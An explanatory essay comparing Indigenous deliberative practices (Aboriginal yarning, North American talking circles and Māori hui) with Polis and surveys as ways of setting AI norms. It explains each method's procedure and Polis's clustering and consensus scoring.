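# Yarning, talking circles and hui compared with Polis and surveys for setting AI norms

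## Two ways of asking a community what an AI should do

Yarning, talking circles and hui are Indigenous practices in which people explore or settle a matter by speaking about it together. Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in Australia yarn, many Indigenous nations in North America hold talking circles, and Māori in Aotearoa New Zealand hold hui. "Circle methods" here means all three, though they differ in origin, purpose and authority. Polis is open-source software that lets people submit short statements and vote on one another's, then groups the participants by voting pattern. AI developers and civic groups have used Polis and surveys to ask the public how AI systems should behave. In both, each person answers alone and a rule combines the answers. In a circle method, any position people reach comes from talking with others to whom they remain answerable afterwards.

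### AI norms and the reasons for asking the public

AI norms are rules or principles for how an AI system should behave, such as admitting when it is unsure or refusing to help anyone build a bomb. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes its norms in a document called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes a small set of hard rules, which no user can override, from a larger set of defaults, which apply until someone gives the model other instructions. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, writes a constitution. According to Anthropic's post *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), each principle typically took the form of an instruction to choose one kind of response over another, and a grader model used it to compare pairs of responses during training. A sentence in a constitution can therefore change what a chatbot tells a very large number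 of people.

OpenAI argues that even an intelligent model cannot work out from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe" how to settle trade-offs between values on which people disagree. It grants that intelligence can often replace detailed rules where success is objective, as in mathematics. Somebody has to decide the trade-offs between values, and so far developers have mostly done so. Anthropic acknowledged that having its employees write its model's constitution gave developers an "outsized role" in selecting the model's values.

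That discomfort is the usual reason for going to the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), the research paper on the same project, starts from the view that developers should not be the only people who decide how a language model behaves. The Collective Intelligence Project, which ran the exercise with Anthropic, argued in *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* that if generative AI is going to shape how people work and communicate on a mass scale, they need a say in how it behaves. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 2025 on similar grounds, and its *Collective alignment* (2025) also gives a more institutional motive, to increase the legitimacy of the way the company shapes its models.

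A larger survey might not satisfy everyone. *He Waka Eke Noa*, a preprint on Aboriginal and Māori knowledge in AI governance, argues that such governance remains rooted in Western paradigms and often marginalises Indigenous perspectives and rights. It draws on a literature review and three case studies of Indigenous-led initiatives, and does not test one consultation method against another. But if this criticism is right, it applies to how people are consulted as well as to who is included, because inviting more Aboriginal or Māori people to vote on statements would not change the method of deciding.

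### Aggregation, deliberation and consensus

Aggregation means combining people's separate votes or answers into one result by a fixed rule, as in an election count. Suppose organisers say they will keep a proposed AI norm if more than 60 per cent of participants agree with it. If ten people mark it "agree" or "disagree" and seven agree, the norm stays. The ten don't need to have met, and the seven may have agreed for reasons that contradict one another.

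In deliberation, people give one another reasons before they decide, and may change their minds. Some theorists of democracy consider deliberation central and voting secondary, and *Practicing Democracy from Childhood* (Smith, Napan and Hunter, 2021) adopts this view in its account of traditional Māori decision-making. People can also deliberate and then vote. *Decision rules*, a guide for community groups from CommunityNet Aotearoa, notes that a hui which usually proceeds by consensus may still end with a vote to formalise the decision. Promoters of Polis describe it as a tool for large-scale deliberation. Its participants do read what others have written, but they respond by voting rather than replying. How far this counts as deliberation depends on how much direct reply one thinks deliberation requires.

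Consensus is the most ambiguous of the three words. In everyday English it can mean unanimity, a comfortable majority, or that nobody objected strongly enough to block a decision. Polis defines it numerically. The software sorts people who voted alike into opinion groups, so participants don't choose their group and may not know its other members. Each statement then receives a score for group-aware consensus, which is highest when every opinion group tends to agree with it. (Participedia's *Polis* (2023), an entry in an online catalogue of participation methods, calls this measure "group-informed consensus".) In hui, as Smith and colleagues describe them, consensus is a position that people reach through discussion and that every member of the community then has a responsibility to uphold.

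### The circle methods and the ideas behind them

Yarning is a form of conversation that builds relationships and shares knowledge through story. Bessarab and Ng'andu (2010) explain in *Yarning About Yarning as a Legitimate Method in Indigenous Research* that when an Aboriginal person says "let's have a yarn", they mean "let's talk". The talk has to go both ways. The word also has a more formal use, which Barlo, Boyd and colleagues (2020) describe in *Yarning as protected space* as a structured practice of negotiation and information sharing with its own protocols. Its forms are as diverse as the Aboriginal nations themselves. The relationships in a yarn extend beyond the people present to Country, which in Aboriginal usage means land, waters, living things and ancestors as one whole, to which people owe duties. Barlo and colleagues trace the rules of yarning back to law that the Ancestors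 gave.

In a talking circle, people speak in turn, often holding an object that gives them the right to speak. Guidance from Trent University in Canada suggests using something from nature, such as a stick or a feather. The University of Calgary adds that no voice in the circle carries more weight than another, that anyone may pass, and that protocols vary by region. Barlo and colleagues present the talking circle as the North American counterpart of yarning, which is a helpful introduction, though the two practices are not the same.

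A hui is a Māori gathering. *Kei a Koe, Chair!* (Stephens, 2022) applies the term to tribal assemblies of thousands and to office meetings of fewer than ten. People hold hui under tikanga, the Māori norms of correct conduct and procedure. Many Māori regard tikanga as law, and the New Zealand Law Commission's *He Poutama* (2023) describes it as a system of law. For Stephens, a norm of tikanga is something people accept as binding on themselves, whereas an AI norm is something a company tries to train into a product.

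Two more Māori terms concern who may speak for what. Whakapapa is genealogy that links living people to ancestors, descendants and the natural world. In Stephens's account, each acknowledged connection brings obligations and entitlements. Mana whenua are the Māori group with customary authority over an area (mana is, among other things, authority, and whenua is land). People holding a hui about a river or a burial ground would ordinarily need to know who the mana whenua are.

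All of this varies between peoples. Smith and colleagues stress that each iwi, or tribe, has its own procedures and that there is no single Māori voice. A claim about "Indigenous consensus" without a named people or place is probably too vague to check.

### A conversation, an assembly and a map

The methods also serve different purposes, which limits how far they can be compared. Most of the published work on yarning treats it as conversation and as a research method. Bessarab used it to interview 38 people in Perth and Broome about growing up as women and men in their families. Barlo developed his version with nine Elders, five from Australia and four from Canada, for a doctoral thesis on the dignity of Aboriginal men. These yarns produced knowledge and lasting relationships, but they were not meant to produce binding rules. The literature on talking circles has a similar emphasis. The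 scoping review *Talking, Sharing, Healing* covers 87 articles on their use as an assessment method in public health research. The published record may mislead, because a community that settles a quarrel by yarning has little reason to publish a methods paper about it. Still, there is little documentation to support presenting yarning as a procedure for making rules.

A hui can make decisions that bind a group. In 1862, with war approaching between the Waikato tribes and colonial forces, the Waikato leader Wiremu Tamihana called representatives of all the tribes to a meeting at Peria. The meeting proclaimed a boundary that closed two roads, and in the account that Stephens quotes, Tamihana told the gathering that this was to be law for them for ever. Some hui today make decisions under statute. According to Tupu.nz, a website for owners of Māori land, the quorum for an owners' hui under Te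 Ture Whenua Māori Act starts at three owners in attendance. Many other hui, such as funerals, make no binding decisions.

Polis produces a map of opinion that shows which statements drew support and how the opinion groups differ, and somebody else decides how to act on it. In the 2023 exercise, Anthropic and its partner kept the statements that passed a threshold in both opinion groups, removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and reworded the results for training. They were open about how much judgement this took. After the 2025 survey, OpenAI likewise decided what to do with the changes that respondents' answers suggested, adopting some, deferring others and setting others aside.

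So it would be unfair to fault Polis for not binding anyone, or a yarn for not producing a percentage. A hui's decision binds only the people whose hui it is. If a hui decided how chatbots should treat its people's ancestors, a company in California would not have to comply unless it agreed to or a law required it. On AI norms, a developer could therefore treat both a hui's decision and a Polis map as advice.

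### The ancestor story

A hypothetical case helps show the differences. Someone asks an AI assistant about a community's ancestors, and the assistant finds a story about them on a public website. May it retell the story?

The difficulty is whether finding a story online settles who may tell it. Indigenous data sovereignty is the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data about their communities, knowledge and lands. Under that principle, a story being on a web page doesn't prove that others have permission to tell it. Barlo and colleagues cite earlier work by Bessarab on how dreaming stories set protocols for behaviour and outlined people's responsibilities, so a retelling that drops or garbles a part may also misstate someone's law. But the community may want its story widely known, or the person asking may be a descendant who grew up elsewhere and has no one to ask.

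A Polis participant would see a series of short statements on a screen, such as "The AI should not retell a community's ancestor stories without its permission", and mark each one agree, disagree or pass. If no statement matched her view, she could write one for others to vote on. In a survey like OpenAI's, she would read the user's request and four possible answers, then rank the answers and explain her ranking. In one answer the AI might tell the story in full, and in another it might decline and direct the user to the community.

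In a yarn, she and the others would probably begin with who they are and how they are connected, rather than with a prepared statement. In the research setting Bessarab and Ng’andu describe, this social yarn builds trust and determines what people will later tell or withhold. She might then recall who first told her the story, and whether it was hers to pass on. In a talking circle, she would wait for the feather to reach her, and could pass it on without speaking. In a hui, someone would introduce the reason for meeting, and speakers would stand to address it without interruption. They might well decide that the discussion shouldn't start with the assistant, and first ask whose whakapapa the story carries and whether anyone has spoken to the mana whenua of the place where it happened. A Polis participant can add a statement raising these questions, but the organisers have already set the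 topic.

The methods can be compared on dissent, relationships, absent parties and scale. Someone who objects in Polis votes "disagree" and may land in a smaller opinion group, while someone who objects in a hui does so in front of people they will see again, and may afterwards have to uphold what the group decided. People may also leave a yarn or a hui with obligations to one another that a vote on a screen does not create. Absent parties are those who are affected but do not take part. In the ancestor story, they include relatives whom no organiser reached, descendants not yet born, the ancestors themselves, and the animals and places in the story. On scale, about 1,000 Americans cast 38,252 votes in the exercise that Anthropic ran in 2023. If each had spoken for three minutes in a single circle, it would have lasted about fifty hours.

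## How yarning, talking circles and hui proceed

### The four types of yarning

In a conversation that Bessarab and Ng’andu give as typical, Bessarab visits a man she wants to interview, asks how he has been and accepts a cup of tea. He asks where she is from. She tells him she is from Broome and names her parents' peoples and the families she is related to. He asks about someone he knows, who turns out to be her cousin, and says the cousin is a good guy. Then he asks what she wanted to talk about.

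This is social yarning, one of four types that the two researchers identified from their doctoral fieldwork in 2002. Bessarab's was the study in Perth and Broome. Bridget Ng'andu spent six months in Botswana on a case study of how the country made its HIV/AIDS policy, with 50 participants, and gathered community workers' stories for it. Each had independently decided to work through conversation. Setswana, which Ng'andu shared with her participants, has a phrase that means much the same as "let's have a yarn".

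Social yarning can include gossip, jokes and advice, and may take more than one visit. It lets people work out who a stranger is, and relax. When Ng'andu greeted one woman in Setswana, the woman admitted she had worried about having to speak perfect English to a researcher.

Research topic yarning has a purpose and a definite beginning and end. Bessarab marked the start by becoming more formal. She thanked one woman for agreeing to talk, gave the date and asked what it had been like to be a girl in her family. She usually kept her tape recorder off until this point, and only two people refused to be recorded. Ng'andu sometimes signalled the start by switching hers on. A clear signal protects speakers, who might say things in casual conversation that they would not want in a thesis.

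Therapeutic yarning starts unplanned, when a person discloses something painful. One man told Bessarab that his greatest shame was having hit his partner. She asked whether he had seen anyone do that when he was growing up, and he remembered his father's aggression towards his mother, and going outside to chop wood while they fought. She tried to move on, but saw how upset he was and returned to the subject because he wanted to talk about it. The research stopped until he felt ready to resume. Bessarab and Ng'andu do not regard this as counselling, but Hunter, in the textbook chapter *Yarning*, asks for a professional with clinical skills and knowledge of First Peoples' cultures to facilitate it. Yarns about how a chatbot should talk to bereaved people would probably need such a professional present.

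Collaborative yarning is talk between people who are working something out together, in this case the two researchers. They compared notes and found they had made the same mistake. Each had interrupted participants who seemed to be going off topic, and the transcripts later showed that they had cut off what they wanted to hear. The participants had been getting to the point indirectly, in the language they used at home rather than academic language.

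The types have no fixed order, and Hunter notes that all four can occur in one session. Social yarning usually comes first, and the research yarn may turn into a therapeutic one and then resume. Bessarab and Ng'andu suggest that it may be time to finish when the speaker starts repeating herself. They also suggest agreeing on a time limit beforehand, because some researchers wrongly assume that Aboriginal people have nothing else to do.

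Other academics told Bessarab that yarning was not a genuine research method. She and Ng'andu answer that it has its own conventions, such as the signal that opens the research yarn, and that a researcher can follow them rigorously. They also claim that yarning can bring out information that more formal methods miss. The interrupted stories make this plausible, but neither study compared yarning with another kind of interview, so the claim rests on the researchers' own experience.

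Groups can also yarn, in what Hunter calls a yarning circle. Her main example is the Yoorrook Justice Commission, a truth-telling inquiry into injustices against Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in the state of Victoria. Between March and June 2022, before the commission decided how to conduct the inquiry, five commissioners held 29 yarning circles with 200 Elders, about seven to a circle. The commissioners explained their work and asked what to investigate first. The Elders asked questions too, and many said that earlier inquiries had changed nothing. These circles were closer to public consultation than Bessarab's interviews were, although the commissioners still decided what to do with what they heard.

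### Who controls a yarn

Bessarab and Ng'andu gently steered their yarns, while Barlo and colleagues leave control to the speaker. The researcher does not interrupt or redirect, and saves any questions for the end or another session. The methods differ partly because they suit different occasions. Stuart Barlo asked the nine Elders in his study what yarning meant in their communities, then adopted one of the most formal layers they described, which an Elder uses to pass on particular knowledge to a listener who is there to learn.

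The six protocols for such a yarn are gift, control, freedom, space, inclusiveness and gender specificity. Listeners accept and value knowledge as a gift. Speakers control the length, direction and form of the yarn, and may prefer to dance or draw. They share only what they wish. The space must be culturally suitable and physically comfortable. Everybody is welcome, and the researcher must listen closely. The topic may depend on the gender or age of the people present.

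Under Barlo and colleagues' protocol, participants consider who should hear what before the yarn begins. This might have helped Bessarab. When a man began to tell her about his early sexual experiences, her first reaction was to change the subject. She and Ng'andu later agreed that the problem was less his wish to talk about it than her doubt about whether it was appropriate. The protocol is in tension with inclusiveness, since a yarn open to everybody may have to avoid some topics.

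Barlo and colleagues add seven principles: reciprocity, responsibility, relationship, dignity, equality, integrity and self-determination. Some would appear in any code of research ethics, such as self-determination, which lets a participant leave at any time. Others go further, such as responsibility, which includes maintaining the relationship well after the research has ended. Many Aboriginal communities have had bad experiences with researchers who did not do this. The principles also apply to the stories themselves, because Barlo and colleagues hold that knowledge is alive and has agency. A researcher should therefore be honest with a story about how she will use it, and should not change its meaning.

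One of the nine, the Gumbaynggirr Elder Larry Kelly, told the same story three times to bring out three different aspects of his life. Barlo and colleagues mention this as a difficulty in coding the transcripts. Anthropic and its partner removed duplicate Polis statements in 2023, and doing the same to Kelly's yarn would lose the part of its meaning that the repetition carried.

Afterwards the researcher goes back to the participants. Barlo returned each Elder's yarn with his analysis and offered the chance to add or withdraw anything, and all of them added something. Recommendations go first to the participants, then to their community in a form it can use, such as another yarning circle or a piece of artwork, and only then to universities and funders. The Elders also insisted on being named, although researchers normally make participants anonymous.

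The main result of a yarn is a relationship, with duties that continue after the conversation. The stories people tell in it still belong to them. If an AI company held a yarn about whether its assistant may retell an ancestor story, the company would not own what it heard, and it would have to bring its draft rule back to the same people and ask whether it had understood them.

### A turn in a talking circle

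A talking circle relies on a speaking object. *Talking Circles Explanation* (2021), guidance for schools from the First Nations Education Steering Committee (FNESC), describes a basic version. Participants sit so that they can all see one another. One person, often the leader, introduces the topic. Participants then pass the object around, and whoever holds it speaks while the others give their full attention.

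Besides sticks and feathers, First Nations Pedagogy Online mentions a peace pipe, a sacred shell and a wampum belt, which is woven from shell beads. The University of Waterloo's *Welcome to Circle* says Indigenous people often use an eagle feather or another sacred object, perhaps one given to an elder or passed down through generations. A school class can choose a stone it likes, but FNESC recommends using the stone only in talking circles so that it keeps its significance.

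The direction of turns can also have a meaning. In *Walk With Me*, a research project on drug poisoning in small cities in British Columbia, turns pass to the left to signal that people intend to speak from the heart. The team says it received its circle teaching from Barb Whyte, an Elder of the Pentlatch First Nation. In South Texas College's *Talking Circles*, the object travels clockwise, which is also to the left if everyone faces inwards. *Talking Circles*, a guide from the training company Global Learning Partners, allows either direction.

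A circle may go round once or many times. Global Learning Partners describes the fuller practice as continuing "until everyone's heart is empty". South Texas College says people may speak for as long as they wish, provided they keep the others in mind. Someone who wants to answer a remark has to wait for the object to come back, and by then several people will have spoken and the wish to answer may have passed. The wait prevents quick rebuttals and makes it hard to correct a simple mistake before other speakers build on it.

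Global Learning Partners asks people who pass to give their name and then silently hand the object to the next person, so the group still acknowledges that they are there. Polis also has a "pass" button, but it applies to a single statement. In a circle with several rounds, someone who passed at first can speak later, after hearing the others.

Most guides put one person in charge of all this, and some call that person the keeper. In MEDLab's *Talking Circle*, a short summary of a handbook by Kay Pranis, the keeper opens the circle, explains the guidelines and starts passing the object. Trent University also has the facilitator choose the object, explain where such objects come from and remind people to keep what they hear confidential.

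Accounts differ on how much authority this involves. The Native American Rights Fund's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a circle in which everyone has an equal place and there is no hierarchy. *Nehiyawak (Cree) women's strategies for aging well* describes Cree circles at Maskwacîs, Alberta, in which the facilitators counted as equal members. In First Nations Pedagogy Online's account, the Chief usually opens the conversation and others respond. These accounts are compatible if opening a discussion gives the Chief no extra weight in it. But even when everyone gets an equal turn, whoever words the first question has some influence over the answers.

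### Where talking circles come from, and where they have gone

The talking circle probably has no single origin. *From Weaving Healthy Families to Weaving Healthy Communities* connects the practice with parliamentary procedure among the Woodland tribes of the Midwest, who historically reached consensus this way. The Conflict Resolution Institute at the University of Denver traces the talking stick to the speaker's staff, which many tribes had, especially on the Northwest Coast. People used the staff at council meetings and ceremonies, and a leader might carry one as a sign of authority, which again complicates the idea of a circle without rank. Many non-Native people learn yet another version. Living Justice Press' *The Indigenous Origins of Circles and How Non-Natives Learned About Them* (2018) says the form in the press's own books most closely reflects the practice of the Plains peoples.

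Native nations also borrow from one another. The Native American Rights Fund explains that all nations had ways of dealing with disputes, and that a community that lost its knowledge of a process during colonisation may consult another nation's model. So a community may be reviving its own circle or using one adopted from elsewhere. Someone who wants to hold a talking circle about AI norms would need to ask the local people which it is, rather than rely on a general handbook.

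According to the Native American Rights Fund, Native people may in many cases have helped non-Native people adapt their practices into peacemaking circles and sentencing circles, where people discuss what should happen to an offender. Both are now part of restorative justice, which tries to repair the harm of a crime as well as punish it. *A Critical Review of the Native American Tradition of Circle Practices* defines restorative justice as a circle practice that seeks healing for both the abused and the abuser. Washington State University Extension's *Timeless traditions* (2019) lists classroom management, civic dialogue and therapy among the other modern practices that grew out of Native circles.

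Talking circles can change considerably when they are adapted for a programme. In the one that *Prevention of commercial tobacco use among Native American youth* describes, a trained facilitator used a manual to lead school students through ten weekly sessions on causes of youth smoking, such as stress and peer pressure. This differs from a circle that continues until nobody has anything left to say. Living Justice Press insists that circles are "far more than a technique", and using a manual risks treating them as one. In this case, though, the researchers planned the work with a Midwestern tribe and a committee of eight of its members, who were presumably entitled to adapt the practice for their own children.

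Researchers also use talking circles in place of focus groups. *Tribal-Led Commercial Tobacco Prevention* reports on six circles with 44 people in California in 2023 and 2024, half of them online, where participants can't physically pass a feather. The evaluators say that a focus group typically produces a transcript, while the data from a talking circle is the consensus people reach by talking. In Kahnawake, a Mohawk community in Canada, five circles of two to seven people, lasting about two hours each on average, helped reconstruct the history of a local diabetes prevention project. *Understanding community-based participatory research through a social movement framework* describes how participants worked towards statements that everyone felt able to agree with.

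A talking circle of this kind produces a shared account in words its members recognise. It may also produce a decision, as in the Woodland example. A developer who asked such a circle about the ancestor story might receive two or three sentences that everyone in it could accept, but no record of how many members would have voted for each possible rule.

### The order of a hui

The hui is the most ceremonial of the three practices. CommunityNet Aotearoa gives the example of a hui on a marae, a community's meeting ground and its buildings. The tangata whenua, or people of the place, welcome the visitors with a ceremony called a pōwhiri, and speakers from each side greet the other. They acknowledge the meeting house, the ancestors and the dead, then their own mountain, river and tribe. Each speaker's supporters follow with a song. The last visitor to speak lays down a koha, or gift. Hosts and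 visitors then greet one another in person and share a meal, after which the visitors become part of the tangata whenua.

When the business starts, the people in the room already know how they are connected to one another, much as Bessarab and her host did by the time he had made the tea. The business usually opens with a karakia, a prayer or ritual chant. Someone then introduces the take, or reason for meeting, the gathering decides on the procedure, and speakers talk without interruption.

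In the traditional hui that Smith and colleagues describe, speakers followed a strict order of rank and alternated between hosts and visitors. Not everyone had the right to speak, and those who didn't make speeches sang, welcomed guests or cooked. A chief's opinion carried more weight than others' but did not settle the matter. A hui had no set closing time and finished when people had heard all the perspectives and agreed on a decision, which speakers in later hui could cite as a precedent. Today a vote may formalise what the discussion has settled. The hui then ends with farewells, in which people deal with loose ends and reaffirm their ties, and a karakia.

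The rule against interrupting protects the speaker's right to finish, but it does not require listeners to be silent. Stephens cites the linguist Janet Holmes, who found that people talked over one another more in Māori workplace meetings than in other meetings. In the hui that Stephens recorded, listeners often said "kia ora" while someone was speaking, as a respectful way to thank or agree with the speaker.

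CommunityNet cites Joan Metge, who wrote a guide to adapting hui for other settings and treats the rules of hui as guidelines that need changing to suit the occasion. She considers five of them basic: people use physical space to express relationships, distinguish hosts from visitors, frame the discussion with prayer and ceremony, choose a suitable mode of discussion, and manage the discussion together as a group. This shared management distinguishes a hui from a talking circle with a keeper.

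A hui can also change the rules that govern hui. In 1923 a gathering of the Te Arawa tribes put its protocol in writing, including a rule that people should travel to a tangihanga, or funeral, in daylight. Three of the tribes met again in 1975 to review it. Some people could no longer travel in daylight, so the hui allowed arrivals at night until midnight. Stephens reproduces the record, with the addition after the old rule. The record resembles the revision history of an AI company's model specification, but the people who amended the hui's rule were the ones who would have to follow it.

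### Five norms of tikanga

Stephens argues that five norms of tikanga shape what a hui can decide. People use whakapapa to know who has rights and obligations. Whanaungatanga is the relationship between people and the support they owe one another because of it. It can include people who share a purpose but have no blood tie, so an urban organisation can have it. Mana is authority and standing. People inherit some of it and can earn or lose it by what they do, and a leader's mana can raise or lower that of the whole group.

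Tapu sets a person, place or thing apart under restriction, and keeps the force of mana under control. Utu is a return for what someone has done. It may be a gift that answers a gift, a speech that answers a speech, or a penalty. (In her abstract and conclusion, Stephens lists rangatiratanga, a group's authority over its own affairs, where the body of the article has utu.)

She shows the norms working together after 16 Māori schoolchildren and two adults drowned near the mouth of the Mōtū river in 1900. Searchers did not recover all the bodies, and the presence of the dead made the water highly tapu. Local leaders used their mana to impose a rāhui, or prohibition, for up to five years. People could not fish for kahawai in the river, or gather seafood or sail along the coast. Whakapapa connected the affected communities, some of them far from the river mouth, and the disaster strengthened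 their relationships. Under utu, a community that broke the ban could lose its possessions. Several communities renamed themselves in memory of the drowned, and people have continued to observe a Saturday rāhui on the river into modern times.

The norms of tikanga set out what people have to take into account, such as who is connected to the dead and who has the standing to close a river, and people then work out an answer that respects all of it. A threshold such as 60 per cent approval, by contrast, can be applied to any statement, whatever it is about.

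### The chair who tried to step down

Stephens set out to examine whether such norms still constrain decisions in a city office, which is harder to establish. Her project recruited three urban Māori organisations in 2016: a parents' and teachers' group at a school in Porirua, a Wellington community centre's subcommittee on the Treaty of Waitangi, and a Māori media trust. Each made decisions on behalf of people who were not at its meetings. The researchers recorded two hui at each organisation between April 2017 and February 2018 and looked in the transcripts for what participants seemed to feel bound by. Her article analyses one of the six hui, a meeting of the media trust in December 2017.

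The trust was small and publicly funded, and had recently faced possible closure. Its members came from various tribes and were not related, though they had known one another for years. Stephens, who was a member, gives the participants invented initials. The two who matter most are SK, the long-standing chair, and DA, who had been secretary since 1994. SK had missed almost a year of meetings, longer than the trust's constitution allowed. He thought he should step down, and the hui had to decide whether to let him.

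Before the meeting started, DA whispered to SK that SK was chairing. SK asked DA to do it instead, since SK had been away so long. DA agreed, replying in Māori that he would respect the request of SK's tribe, as though the whole tribe had asked. DA then opened the hui with a karakia. SK stood to acknowledge the dead and greet the living, as custom required, and while doing so he mentioned his absence twice more and thanked the others for carrying the load. At the second mention DA looked up sharply and seemed to grimace. SK finished by handing over to DA with the words "Kei a koe chair" ("over to you, chair").

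DA stood at once and told SK that SK's absence had not distanced him from the board, which wanted him to stay on. SK had been there for 20 years and knew a great deal. DA recalled a leader they had both known, now dead, who had fought for the same cause. He spoke of members of SK's tribe who had worked for the trust, and passed on a greeting from a woman who had telephoned. The other members voiced their support, all before the meeting reached its first item of business.

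About 42 minutes in, the hui turned to the appointment of a chair. SK said that he was struggling to get to meetings, that DA was already doing the work, and that he would be happy to stay on as an ordinary member. DA answered that, in terms of "the tikanga and seniority" and how the Māori world looked at the trust, there was only one candidate, and that keeping SK was "just so right". SK tried again, saying that he had not done a very good job and that the trust needed a chair who could be there throughout such an important stage.

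Stephens herself then suggested that the two men share the position, and SK accepted. DA preferred the clarity of a single chair and said he would be content if SK came to three of the year's five meetings. Another member, MB, proposed a deputy to run the meetings SK missed. DA pointed out that the constitution already provided for one, although the trust had never formally appointed anybody. Stephens reports palpable relief in the room. A few minutes later MB nominated SK as chair, DA seconded him and the others nodded. SK asked whether this was still what they wanted. DA declared the motion carried, and the members then elected him deputy.

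Formally, this was an election with one candidate. Stephens calls the vote a pro-forma moment of "Pākehā law" (Pākehā are New Zealanders of European descent) and argues that the members had already decided according to tikanga some time before. In her reading, SK had cast doubt on his own mana, and because he was chair, this also threatened the trust's mana. DA's speech was utu, a return that restored the balance. DA reminded SK of what he still owed by invoking his whakapapa and his relationships with the living and the dead. Observing tapu, through the karakia and the greeting to the dead, put the meeting in order but did not decide the outcome. Once the members accepted that SK's mana had to be upheld, they could not simply let him go. They still had to settle who would run the meetings, and the written constitution provided a way to do that.

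A more ordinary explanation is that a small organisation under threat has good reason to keep a well-connected chair, and that colleagues will often talk a modest person out of resigning. Stephens acknowledges that politics and pragmatism played a part. Because tikanga and self-interest favoured the same outcome, this hui cannot show which had more influence. A stronger test would be a hui in which tikanga required something the members wanted to avoid. The transcript does, however, show DA explicitly giving tikanga as a reason, and SK yielding after arguing against the result several times. Stephens was both a participant and the analyst, which helped her understand the allusions but means that readers depend on her interpretation of them.

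Stephens presents the study as a pilot and asks for more data. Speaking Māori may have conveyed the norms more strongly than speaking English would have, so a hui mostly in English might turn out differently. DA's speech about SK's connections was in Māori and came before the formal business, and she thinks the minutes probably didn't record it in full. An outsider reading the minutes would find the motion and the result, but little of the reasoning.

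The people at the hui treated its decision as binding, including the man who had argued against it. Stephens could not tell how far members of the organisation who had not attended felt bound by it.

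## How Polis and surveys turn votes into rules for AI

The minutes of a hui may record a decision but leave out most of the reasoning. Polis stores every vote, but the only reasons it stores are those in people's statements, so it uses the votes alone to identify where participants agree. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who work on the software, explain its method in *Polis: Scaling Deliberation by Mapping High Dimensional Opinion Spaces*.

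### From votes to opinion groups

The organiser of a Polis conversation writes a prompt, such as "How should an AI assistant treat stories about people's ancestors?", and usually adds some seed statements so that the first participants have something to vote on. Participants vote on one statement at a time and can also write their own. The Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, limits participants' statements to 140 characters, and Small and colleagues would like each statement to express a single position.

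The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agree vote counts as +1, a disagree vote as −1 and a pass as 0. Many cells stay empty because, as the Computational Democracy Project's *Sparse Matrix* explains, many participants never see many of the statements. The next step needs a number in every cell, so Polis fills each gap with the mean of the votes cast on that statement. If only three people have voted on a statement, and two agreed and one passed, the mean is 0.67, and the software treats anyone who never saw the statement as having voted 0.67.

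This is a common way to handle missing data, and the filled-in numbers affect only where the woman appears on the map, not the count of votes for the statement. But they may make her look more like the average participant than she is. People who have voted very little would bunch together in the middle, so Polis removes anyone with fewer than seven votes. The Computational Democracy Project's *Minimum Voting Threshold* calls seven a "magic number" and says the threshold is sometimes stricter.

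Principal components analysis reduces each remaining participant's list of numbers, one per statement, to two. It finds the combination of statements on which participants differ most, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining differences. A participant's scores on these two combinations give her position on a flat map, where people who voted alike tend to be close together. The filled-in averages pull people towards the centre, so the software multiplies each person's distance from it by the square root of the ratio of total statements to statements they voted on. Somebody who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without this correction.

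Polis's two-dimensional map of voters can leave out much of the variation in their votes. In a 2015 Polis conversation about Uber in Taiwan, the two dimensions captured 22 per cent and 6.2 per cent of that variation. People placed close together on the map may still disagree about much that it does not show.

A method called K-means then divides the map into opinion groups. It starts with a chosen number of centre points, assigns each participant to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Polis runs K-means twice, first to make up to 100 small clusters, mainly to save computing time, and then to combine these into two to five opinion groups. To choose the number of groups, it compares silhouette scores, which are higher when members of a group are close to one another and far from the other groups.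 The software adopts a new number only after it scores highest four times in a row, because otherwise groups might appear and vanish as votes arrived.

Polis always sorts participants into at least two groups. Even if they agreed about nearly everything, it would divide them along whatever differences remained. The method also does not work well with few people, and Small and colleagues give a lower limit of dozens of participants and tens of statements. They have heard of a small Dungeons & Dragons club that used Polis successfully to plan its game, but a family or a small tribal committee would usually be better off talking.

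### The agreement score

Once it has the groups, Polis estimates how likely a member of each group is to agree with each statement:

estimated agreement = (1 + agree votes) / (2 + all votes)

Adding 1 to the agreements and 2 to the votes prevents a handful of votes from producing an extreme estimate. If nobody in a group has voted, the estimate is one half. If one person has voted and agreed, it is two thirds rather than 100 per cent. With hundreds of votes, the additions barely change the estimate. A pass counts as a vote but not as an agreement, so it lowers the estimate as much as a disagreement does.

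The group-aware consensus score is the product of these estimates over all the groups. Suppose 98 people in one group vote on the statement "The AI should not retell a community's ancestor stories without its permission", and 88 agree. The estimate is 89/100, or 0.89. In the other group, 48 people vote and 24 agree, which gives 25/50, or 0.50. The score is 0.89 × 0.50, or about 0.45. Across both groups, 77 per cent of voters agreed, so organisers who kept every statement with more than 60 per cent support would keep this one. But if Polis ranked statements by group-aware consensus, this one would come well below a statement that 80 per cent of each group supported, which would score about 0.64.

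Multiplying across groups also makes the score depend on the number of groups. If 90 per cent of each group agrees with a statement, the statement scores 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five. Organisers can rank statements by score within one conversation, but a threshold set for one conversation may be far too strict or too lenient for another.

Polis also looks for statements that distinguish the groups. It divides a group's estimated agreement by the estimate for everyone outside it, which in the ancestor example gives 0.89/0.50, or 1.78. It then multiplies this ratio by a measure of statistical confidence, so that a large difference based on very few votes doesn't rank first. The resulting statements help readers understand, in the participants' own words, who was grouped together and why.

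### Which statements people see

Participants seldom vote on everything, so the order of statements matters. Polis chooses the next one semi-randomly. The chance that a participant will see a statement is proportional to its priority:

priority = [A × (1 − P) × (1 + E) × (1 + 2^(3 − N/5))]²

A is the estimated share of all participants who agree with the statement, and P is the estimated share who pass. E is higher for statements that help to locate people on the map. N is the number of votes on the statement so far. The last factor falls from 9 for a new statement towards 1 as votes accumulate, because the developers wanted new statements to have a chance to "bubble up". Other things being equal, a statement with no votes is 64 times as likely to appear as one with 30, because its last factor is eight times as large (9 compared with 1.125) and the formula squares it.

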